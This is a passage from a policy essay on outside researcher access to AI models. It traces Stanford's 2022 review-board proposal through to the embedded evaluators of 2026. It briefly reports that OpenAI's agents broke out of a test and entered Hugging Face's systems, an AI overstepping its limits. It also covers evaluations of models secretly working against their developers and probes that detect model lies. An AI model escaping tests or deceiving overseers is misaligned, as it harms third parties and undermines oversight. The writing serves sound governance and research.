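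Tran had a point about procedure. Hundreds of people, some of them at very large companies, passed judgment on Kilcher without a hearing, and the letter could not change what he had already done. A board could have offered him advice before the release, at least about the weights. It would also have needed to consider its reviewers' safety. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising Kilcher, who condemned the messages. Publishing reviewers' names by default would make it harder to recruit reviewers for cases like this.

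The letter also conceded that the AI community had no norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly, which makes it awkward to censure someone for breaking them. I think Kilcher could still be censured for the bots. Oakden-Rayner had objected that he experimented on people without telling them or asking their consent, and the rule against that is much older than language models. The field had no comparable rule about releasing the weights, and Hugging Face itself had first decided to leave them up.

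## How developers and open-release advocates responded

No developer seems to have publicly accepted or rejected the review board. The closest thing to an exchange came 16 days after the proposal, when three companies published their own principles and Percy Liang commented on them. EleutherAI and BigScience were not replying to Stanford when they argued for open release, but their arguments include some of the most serious objections to the board.

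### What the acknowledgements show

Liang and colleagues thank people from nearly every developer whose policy they describe. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli at Anthropic, and Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face. The list also includes people from Google, DeepMind, Meta and EleutherAI. The proposal doesn't include their comments, so readers can't tell who supported a board and who opposed it. An employee's comments also don't commit the company to anything.

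Authors in this field often thank people who may well disagree with them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, and it thanks Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which publishes its models. According to a note, even the paper's authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

At a later Stanford event on open models, William Isaac of Google DeepMind spoke about release in general. Stanford HAI reported him as saying that very open release can make a model harder to steer, while very closed release reduces what the wider community learns. Liang and colleagues described much the same tradeoff in 2022. Someone who accepts this tradeoff could still want their own company, rather than a review board, to make all the release decisions.

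### The companies' own principles

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs all sold access to language models. On 2 June 2022 they issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022), asking providers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintended harm and work with other people the technology affects.

The statement shares some of the proposal's aims. It recommends that providers seek advice from people with varied backgrounds and publish what they learn about safety and misuse, which would reduce the duplicated effort that worried Liang and colleagues. But the companies wrote the principles, and each provider would interpret and enforce them for its own models. The statement includes no outside reviewer and no procedure for researchers to request access. It recommends that providers themselves approve customers' applications before they go into production.

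The statement is also mostly about products, which the Stanford proposal leaves out. None of the statement's principles requires a company to let academics study its model.

A board could have helped with exceptions to the companies' rules. The statement says providers should forbid uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics, including race and religion. But a researcher testing whether a model makes biased guesses about people's religion may have to make it guess. The provider decides whether the ban applies to her, and would still decide under the Stanford plan, but only after outsiders had read her proposal and given their advice.

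The three companies hoped their principles would also help people who open-source their models. Some of the measures would not help them, because a provider can limit queries and watch for unusual activity only if the model runs on its own servers. EleutherAI had no such control over GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, commented in support. OpenAI's page has no comments from Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI. VentureBeat thought the endorsements might signal an emerging consensus, but any consensus was mostly among companies that did not release their best models' weights. VentureBeat also called the recommendations abstract and noted that they were unenforceable, even against the signatories. It suspected that the signatories might be preparing for the European Union's AI Act.

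In a comment on the same page, Liang praised the companies for taking a first step "from the perspective of model developers" and said more people from academia, industry and civil society should help write detailed principles and norms. He then referred to the Stanford proposal and repeated its main argument, that "the legitimacy of the process" matters as well as the result.

This was a polite disagreement. The proposal's first complaint was that each company decided alone, so three companies agreeing on principles was an improvement. But they had settled the principles before inviting others to join, and Liang wanted outsiders to help decide them.

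He then questioned representatives of the three companies in a live audio discussion on Twitter. Liang told Potts that they took only one question from the audience. He called the statement well-intentioned but short on detail, and said that "not much has happened" since, though the interview came out only 11 days after the statement.

Liang wanted the companies to commit to targets, as countries do for carbon emissions. For example, a company could promise not to deploy a model until it had passed a safety standard. Potts trusted contracts more, because nobody can enforce a guideline, while a contract can establish who is responsible when a customer's chatbot sends out spam or says something hateful. Liang thought such contracts would be hard to write, because their terms would have to be specific enough for someone to check and people can use these models for an unlimited number of tasks.

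Potts asked who would decide what counts as misuse. He might think he was sharing vital information about world events while somebody else called it spam. Liang had no good answer beyond learning from how social media companies moderate content. The board wouldn't have settled such disputes either, since they come up after deployment.

### The case for open release

EleutherAI mainly argues that important safety research needs the model itself, not just its outputs. A board could recommend giving a researcher the weights, but she would first have to explain what she was looking for, which suits a study of memorisation better than exploration. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that people sometimes discover a model's abilities many months after release, by trying a clever prompt or connecting the model to other software. Nobody could have described these discoveries in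 advance in a two-page proposal. The paper opposes publishing the most dangerous models but concedes that open release is most useful for complex safety problems of this kind.

It is less clear how many problems a larger crowd finds. Solaiman gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta released with a public demo in November 2022. Meta withdrew the demo within three days, after the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. OpenAI offered \$20,000 worth of API credits to people who found safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but few described a problem that its own testers had missed. The public used a demo and a chatbot, so neither case shows that people need a model's weights to find problems. At most, the cases show that letting many people try a model without applying for access can be useful.

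Another argument for open release was the cost of training. EleutherAI argued in its 2022 paper on its 20-billion-parameter model that small laboratories and independent researchers can't afford to train large models, so only large organisations can study them unless somebody publishes one. BigScience released its model BLOOM in July 2022 for a similar reason, objecting that only a few industrial laboratories had the resources and rights to make full use of such models.

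BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Solaiman reports that more than 1,000 researchers developed it in the open, with over 30 working groups on subjects ranging from dataset creation to the carbon footprint. These researchers had a say in what BigScience built, whereas the Stanford board would have had no say in what developers built. In this respect, BigScience was a more thorough experiment in collective decision-making than anything Liang and colleagues proposed.

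Anyone who downloads a model's weights for free still needs machines to run it. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires at least five processors with 80 gigabytes each. Liang and colleagues called access to computing power essential for long-term improvements. A university that can't afford the hardware might get more from using a developer's machines than from weights it can't run, provided that the developer approves its application.

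Open-release advocates distrust anyone with the power to approve applications. Solaiman warns that gatekeepers still make the critical decisions, which contributes to the concentration of power. She also mentions companies whose internal critics could not publish their findings or lost their jobs. Anderljung and colleagues argue that whoever controls access can in practice veto any attempt to examine a model.

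The Stanford plan lets the developer veto access, so a researcher might soften a paper that embarrasses the company to keep her chances of using its next model. If she had the weights on her own machine, she wouldn't need the company's goodwill. I think this is the best argument for open release against this board. It would be weaker against a board that made the final decision itself, though someone with an unfashionable idea would still have to persuade the reviewers.

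People's views on restrictions on release also depend on whom they blame for misuse. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers thought developers are ethically responsible for what others do with a publicly released system. The other half blame whoever misuses the system, so they have less reason to accept restrictions.

### A licence and an application form

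BigScience and Meta both set conditions for the use of their largest models, but neither asked outsiders to review individual projects.

| | BLOOM's licence | Meta's form for the largest OPT model | The Stanford board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Researchers whom Meta approves | Researchers whose proposals the developer approves |
| Who reviews the request | Nobody | Meta | At least three board members, including the developer |
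| Main restriction | A list of forbidden uses | Research only, with no commercial use | The project and type of access in the approved proposal |

BLOOM's licence is a Responsible AI License, which lets people use a model for anything except the purposes it forbids. One forbidden use of BLOOM is giving medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. The model's owner is responsible for enforcing the licence, which Solaiman says is hard when people can download the model, because the owner can't see everything users do with it and going to court takes time and money.

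BLOOM's licence offers everyone the same terms. Ana Duarte, the invented researcher who wanted to study memorisation, could have started work on the model the day it came out, without a reputation or a committee's approval. A fraudster could also have got access just by accepting the terms. The licence starts with general rules, whereas Liang and colleagues wanted to judge particular cases first and derive the rules from those decisions.

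Meta was more restrictive with its 175-billion-parameter OPT model. Academics, industrial research laboratories, and people in government and civil society could apply for the weights, but the licence prohibited commercial use. Liang was therefore wrong when he told Potts that Meta had "just released their model fully openly", because a fully open system in Solaiman's scheme can't restrict who gets access. His description was roughly true of the smaller OPT models, which anyone could download. The written proposal more accurately describes the approach of Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience as "broadly open".

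Meta's form is the closer of the two to the Stanford scheme, since researchers answered a public offer and the developer chose among them, but Meta chose without advice from a board. Meta doesn't seem to have tried adding a few outside reviewers, though the experiment would have taken little effort. It already had a model to share and a stream of applicants, and Susan Zhang of the OPT team had commented on the proposal.

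### Stanford's best reply

Liang and colleagues' best reply is that even if every model that existed in 2022 was acceptable to publish, later ones might not be, and the field should have a way of deciding before such models arrive.

EleutherAI had already accepted part of this argument by ruling out the release of vastly larger models. Both sides therefore thought there was a limit, but they differed over who should set it. EleutherAI had chosen its own, and a less cautious group could choose a higher one.

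*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that open-sourcing has done much more good than harm so far, but gives reasons to expect that balance to change. One reason open-sourcing has worked well for ordinary software is that users benefit from installing updates that fix faults. A safety update to a model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Finding a weakness in a model can also be much easier than repairing it. Both problems are likely to matter more as models become more capable, though the paper calls its conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with the model and its uses.

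This is a good reply to the claim that openness makes a common process unnecessary. It is a weaker defence of the board, because the board would have reviewed researchers' requests for access, and nobody needs to request a model that anyone can download. The board could have influenced EleutherAI only by advising it on whether to publish a model at all. But the proposal's procedure starts with a call for research projects, and Liang and colleagues don't ask the board to check models before the public gets access.

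An open developer could still have used the board to allocate resources that people can't copy. EleutherAI, for example, could have posted a call for proposals to use any spare computing time and asked the board which to accept. This would have been useful, but it has little to do with the danger of releasing a model.

### What later papers took from the proposal

Solaiman's 2023 paper is the most considered response from someone who had commented on the proposal and worked for a company that releases models. She credits Liang and colleagues and the Partnership on AI with making space to discuss release options, and Liang is among the people she thanks. She doesn't take up the review procedure. She wants a new third-party body to bring people together, and she thinks participants need a reason to keep coming and should be accountable for their commitments. She also warns that companies can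 use such initiatives to argue for regulating themselves, and suggests that governments could require documentation and audits for high-risk releases.

Anderljung and colleagues take only the call for diverse examiners from the Stanford proposal, and they give governments an even larger role. They recommend that governments require developers to give qualified outsiders secure access, and that someone accredit or vet these outsiders. Each researcher would be judged once, as Solaiman and colleagues had suggested in 2019. The board would instead have reviewed each project separately, and the developer could still have refused access.

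The Stanford group had moved on to other work by the end of 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) lists the proposal three times in its references, as three separate works, which is a good reason not to measure the proposal's influence by counting citations.

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023), a December 2023 policy brief that Bommasani and Liang co-wrote, emphasises the benefits of open models and recommends that policymakers look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. The notes to the full text, Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), include a link to the 2022 proposal, but this doesn't show that Bommasani and Liang still wanted a board. The emphasis on benefits is compatible with the proposal, though more favourable to open release than the call for caution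 in 2022.

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper, recommends that developers have an explicit reason for the type of release they choose, that others can review this reason, and that policymakers and researchers contribute to it. Such a review could cover the decision to publish weights, which the Stanford procedure doesn't cover. The recommendation clearly resembles the 2022 proposal, but people in several fields had been calling for outside review, so the resemblance isn't evidence of influence.

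*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the proposal once, in a passage on how companies decide to deploy a model. The passage cites it with two other works to support the point that different levels of risk may call for different release strategies. It mentions gradual, gated and hosted release, terms that all appear in Solaiman's paper. The only part of the Stanford proposal that appears in the review is its argument that release isn't all or nothing, which Liang and colleagues had taken from Sastry.

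The complaint about developers setting their own policies is still current, though. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies inconsistently apply capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company promises to act. Some companies treat them as a reason to stop a release, others as a signal to add safeguards. The researchers ask developers, standards bodies, regulators and outside evaluators to work on consistency.

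Ziosi and colleagues also raise a problem that the 2022 proposal didn't consider. Companies often use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside can, and the researchers say that far less is known about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases. They suggest borrowing rules from fields such as nuclear research and the handling of dangerous pathogens. Under the Stanford procedure, outsiders would have had nothing to review until the developer posted a call, and by then its own staff might have been using the model for months.

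## Which of the board's functions exist today

There seems to be no public record that anyone convened the board, and none of the three sources below explains what happened to the idea. In Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), published six weeks after the proposal, Potts described the proposal as containing "concrete policy proposals". *Year in Review 2022*, by Wornow, Bhaskhar and colleagues including Liang, covers CRFM's work for that year and mentions articles in favour of release norms but no board. In August 2024, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, still treated the board as only a proposal.

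Other institutions do some of the work that Liang and colleagues proposed for the board. They differ mostly in who can apply and how much the developer controls.

### Applying to a company

In April 2023 Microsoft Research began giving academics access to the foundation models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, including OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’*, the programme includes 200 projects at universities in 15 countries. The Turing Academic Program had 14 projects.

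Microsoft's application was shorter than the one Liang and colleagues had proposed. For the autumn 2023 round, Microsoft Research (2023) asked for one or two pages on the project's goals, use of resources and expected results. Applicants didn't have to write an ethics statement, although their projects had to fit the uses Microsoft approved for the service. The lead researcher had to be a full-time faculty member at a university or college, which ruled out independent researchers. Microsoft promised answers within ten days of the 12 September deadline.

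Microsoft reviewed the proposals internally, decided at its sole discretion and gave applicants no feedback. It did not promise to keep proposals confidential, even those it rejected, and it could use them to publicise the programme.

Most of the projects Microsoft describes use a model as a tool. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, built a chatbot that helped 213 students with their English essays, and a group of astronomers built one that draws on more than 300,000 papers. A few projects study the models themselves. At Oxford, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from language models, then had them talk to several models and rate the replies. The Stanford board would probably have approved more projects like this one, since the proposal suggested giving priority to safety and bias.

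OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give researchers credits for API access. Harrington and Vermeulen examined the terms in August 2024. OpenAI asked for a research plan and a profile of the researcher, took four to six weeks to process an application, and didn't reply to people it turned down. Anthropic offered \$1,000 in credits for research on safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and evaluated applications on the first Monday of each month. Researchers on Anthropic's programme couldn't fine-tune the models and had to obey the ordinary usage policy, which makes it hard to test whether a model will help with things the policy forbids.

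| Programme | Who reviews | Who decides | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford board, as proposed | At least three members, including the developer | The developer | The public learns if the developer went against the board's advice |
| Microsoft, autumn 2023 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Applicants get no feedback |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Applicants get no reply |
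| Anthropic, August 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear |

Harrington and Vermeulen object that this control lets developers favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. They quote Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, who reported a "strong impression" that access to OpenAI's employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. This is only an impression, but a company can't easily dispel it without publishing its decisions. CRFM's 2021 report had warned of the same suspicion.

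By September 2026 there were more programmes to apply to. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) lists two from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, including an offer of 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, coded ten programmes on ten points, such as who was eligible and how long access lasted. She didn't code who reviewed the applications or whether refusals were public, so the 2024 details in the table may be out of date.

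Lavinda's main finding concerns a problem that Liang and colleagues didn't discuss. After a developer grants a researcher access, the researcher's university may have its own rules about software, student participation and data. She calls the difference between getting access and having permission to use it the "authorization gap".

She had expected the programmes' terms to be full of hidden requirements for universities, but found only three. The terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about whether people used it or what they achieved. In eight or nine, the terms didn't establish that a researcher could start the intended work after an award without further action by a university. That last figure should be treated with caution because it includes unclear cases, and the two AI-assisted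 coding passes behind it agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Lavinda also tracked her own award, a workspace with 25 seats that she planned to use with supervised students and public data. Her university told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She did, and 18 days later she had received only an automatic ticket. This one case doesn't show that delays are common, and the request might have been approved later. But the company could count the seats as awarded while the students were still waiting to use them. A review board that published only its decisions would also have missed the delay.

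### Letting someone else choose

Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to select and vet researchers, hand out subsidised API access and authorise deeper access to models and data. They suggested that an existing public body or an industry-funded organisation could run it, and discussed the Stanford board as a possible design. They summarise the Stanford proposal slightly inaccurately, describing the developer as releasing assets through an API when the 2022 text also allows for releasing weights, and adding "impacted groups" to the board's membership.

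More importantly, their proposal is stronger than Stanford's because they didn't want developers to make the final decision about who gets access. They doubted that companies would agree to this voluntarily. By their account, the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had been unable to get access to models before release, even though companies had promised it. They therefore thought a law might be necessary.

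They also wanted some researchers to have continuing access to a model so as to monitor it over time. The 2022 procedure handles one project at a time. A researcher who wanted to know whether Heron's leaks got worse with each update would have had to keep applying, or persuade the board to approve a project with no clear end.

This independent programme was only a recommendation, but a US public agency already did part of its job. The National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource Pilot takes applications from US researchers who need computing power. Microsoft donated \$20 million in cloud credits, along with access to models. OpenAI donated up to \$1.25 million in credits, including \$1 million for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. The pilot was still on Lavinda's list in September 2026.

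A neutral agency prevents favouritism between applicants, but the donors could still restrict which subjects their gifts supported. Anthropic offered access for ten researchers working on climate change and excluded research on Claude, its own model. Someone like Ana Duarte, the invented researcher who wanted to test what Heron had memorised, could have applied to the agency and still been unable to examine the donor's product.

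The European Union's Digital Services Act makes it harder for companies to refuse. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data from very large online platforms to study the risks they pose to society. A platform may reject a request only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing it would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information. A regulator vets the applications, and the Act allows for an independent advisory body to help. Harrington and Vermeulen thought such a body might judge a project's scientific merit better than a regulator would. Judging merit in this way is close to what the Stanford board would have done.

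As of August 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act required very large platforms to share data with researchers, but it was of limited use to people studying foundation models. It could apply when a very large platform built a model into its service. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public used Copilot, an assistant built on GPT-4, though it didn't give them a general right to examine GPT-4. The EU's AI Act required developers of the riskiest models to test them, but not to give outside researchers access.

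Another proposal from 2024 would help researchers who already have access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, including Bommasani and Liang, published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that March. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended researchers' accounts. Suppose Duarte tests Heron through an ordinary account and repeatedly tries to make it reveal phone numbers. The developer's monitoring software flags her as a criminal, and the developer closes her account.

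A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to take legal action against people who test a model in good faith. Longpre and colleagues also suggested a technical one, in which Duarte would register her identity and research plan in advance. If the software flagged her, the developer could compare her activity with the plan. She could appeal to independent reviewers, who would have to answer by a guaranteed deadline, and the community could see their criteria and decisions. The Stanford proposal did not include an appeal or a deadline.

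The same paper includes an alternative to a single board, in which several organisations would each get an API key and authorise researchers from their own networks, while remaining responsible for any misuse. A researcher rejected by one could try another. This seems to me to handle the problem of representation better than a board of 20 people, at least for API access, because an organisation in Nairobi could vet researchers whom nobody at Stanford knows. It would be a poor way to distribute weights, since the most careless organisation could let them leak. In August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen were still urging developers to adopt safe harbours of this kind.

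### Scoring the companies

Publishing overrides was one way to put public pressure on developers. CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, is another. It scores companies on 100 indicators covering what goes into a model (such as data and labour), the model itself, and how people use it. In the first edition, closed developers scored lower than open ones such as Meta and Hugging Face, and every company scored particularly badly on labour, usage statistics and the effects of its models on society.

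The index can record whether a company has a procedure. For example, Harrington and Vermeulen used its scoring sheets to find out whether OpenAI let users appeal enforcement decisions. But the index can't show whether OpenAI treated a particular researcher fairly, because that would require someone to publish individual decisions. The index has an advisory board, but the board doesn't review requests for access.

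EleutherAI criticised the index within weeks. Stella Biderman, who had commented on the 2022 proposal, co-wrote *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* with three others. According to Harrington and Vermeulen's summary, the paper argues that the index confuses commercial documentation with transparency, encourages companies to improve their scores rather than their openness, and contains factual errors.

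The second complaint seems the most serious to me. Open developers did better in the first edition, which is some reassurance that the index rewards real openness. But a company that wants another point will look for the easiest way to get one, and publishing an appeals policy is easier than answering appeals well.

Any effort companies made to improve their scores doesn't seem to have lasted. Rishi Bommasani's Stanford HAI profile page links to "Transparency in AI is on the Decline", an article by Bommasani, Liang and two colleagues dated 9 December, apparently in 2025. The article's summary says that the industry is withholding key information. A score can embarrass a company but doesn't prevent it from disclosing less the following year.

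### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, to a small group of testers. It isn't clear who chose the testers or whether anyone else could apply. For GPT-4, OpenAI had given early access to about 50 outside researchers, whom it invited for their experience. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI later published an open call for a network of testers and said it wanted more geographic variety, but as of August 2024 it had not published information about the people it accepted. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still uses the phrase "inviting external experts".

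A more ambitious outside review came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits of this review, which was the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

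In September Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

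Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. It is an odd choice for an independent reviewer. Anthropic pays for the work, and it has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund the work themselves, which would remove one source of pressure.

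In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. Jacob Krell said the team had six people, too few to audit a company of that kind. He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about the team's size is fair.

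OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
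| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't tell the public its results on models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

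Zvi approves of the four choices but argues that this isn't what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI says they get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. That is far short of employee-level access, though it is much more than any researcher would get from API credits.

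The companies and the evaluators also argued about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information without seeking approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

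A clause in Apollo's agreement resembles the board's rule about overrides. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo can tell the public that it declined and explain how this limits the report.

This works only if employees are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

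### Chosen evaluators and open proposals

By late November 2026, the September promises had produced a named evaluator and a METR team at Anthropic, and four pilots at OpenAI. These arrangements go further than the Stanford board would have in one respect, because METR and Apollo can look at training and at models that only OpenAI's staff use. An embedded team therefore has a chance of finding a problem that arises months before a model's release.

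But Duarte can't apply to join one of these teams with her own proposal. The companies choose the organisations and negotiate what each may study. She could ask METR or Apollo to take up her question, but they might well decline, because they have only a few weeks or months and an agreed scope. Researchers outside these organisations still have to use the companies' credit programmes. A board would have let a linguist in Ghana propose a test that neither the company nor its evaluators had thought of, and at least two outside reviewers would have assessed her proposal.

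Like the company programmes, the Stanford plan left the agenda and the final decision to the developer. It added a way for people with no connection to the developer to be heard, and a public record of any disagreement between the developer and the board. None of the company programmes seems to combine the two.

Confidentiality makes it hard to add evaluators. The companies fear that embedded staff will take secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If only a handful of organisations can do the work, this rule would worsen the shortage. It is also unclear who would pay for more evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money."

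An auditor may be able to do a good deal without deep access to a model. Goyal and two colleagues, including Daniel Ho, who had given feedback on the Stanford proposal, tried to measure how much access an auditor needs and how far other resources can replace it. They represent the auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe, and train it to carry out an audit. They then vary how much of the target model the probe can access, how many queries it can make, and how many parameters it has, which represents computing power.

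Access starts with the model's answers alone. The next level adds the raw scores behind the answers, and later levels add the model's hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output. Let $P(\ell, n, p)$ be the best result that any of their probes achieves with access level $\ell$, $n$ queries and $p$ parameters. If

$$P(\ell_1, n_1, p_1) = P(\ell_2, n_2, p_2)$$

where $\ell_1$ is lower than $\ell_2$ but $n_1$ is higher than $n_2$, then extra queries have made up for the missing access. An auditor who can't get the second bundle could ask for the first. If no number of extra queries brings the results level, access is something the auditor can't do without.

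They tried this on three audits. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\big|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a person and $a$ is the person's group. More queries and a larger probe improved this estimate more than deeper access did. In the second audit, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different question. Deeper access was decisive in this audit, which makes sense because a dishonest developer can fake an answer more easily than everything that happened inside the model.

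The third audit aimed to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, and access to more layers added little. On kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on, deeper access sometimes didn't help at all, while a larger probe still did.

These results are an early guide, and I wouldn't set rules by them yet. The first two audits used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor doesn't. Better auditing methods might learn more from the same access. But reviewers of access requests would need this kind of evidence. Duarte's reviewers offered her training passages and an unfiltered API in place of Heron's weights, and they had to guess whether that would be enough.
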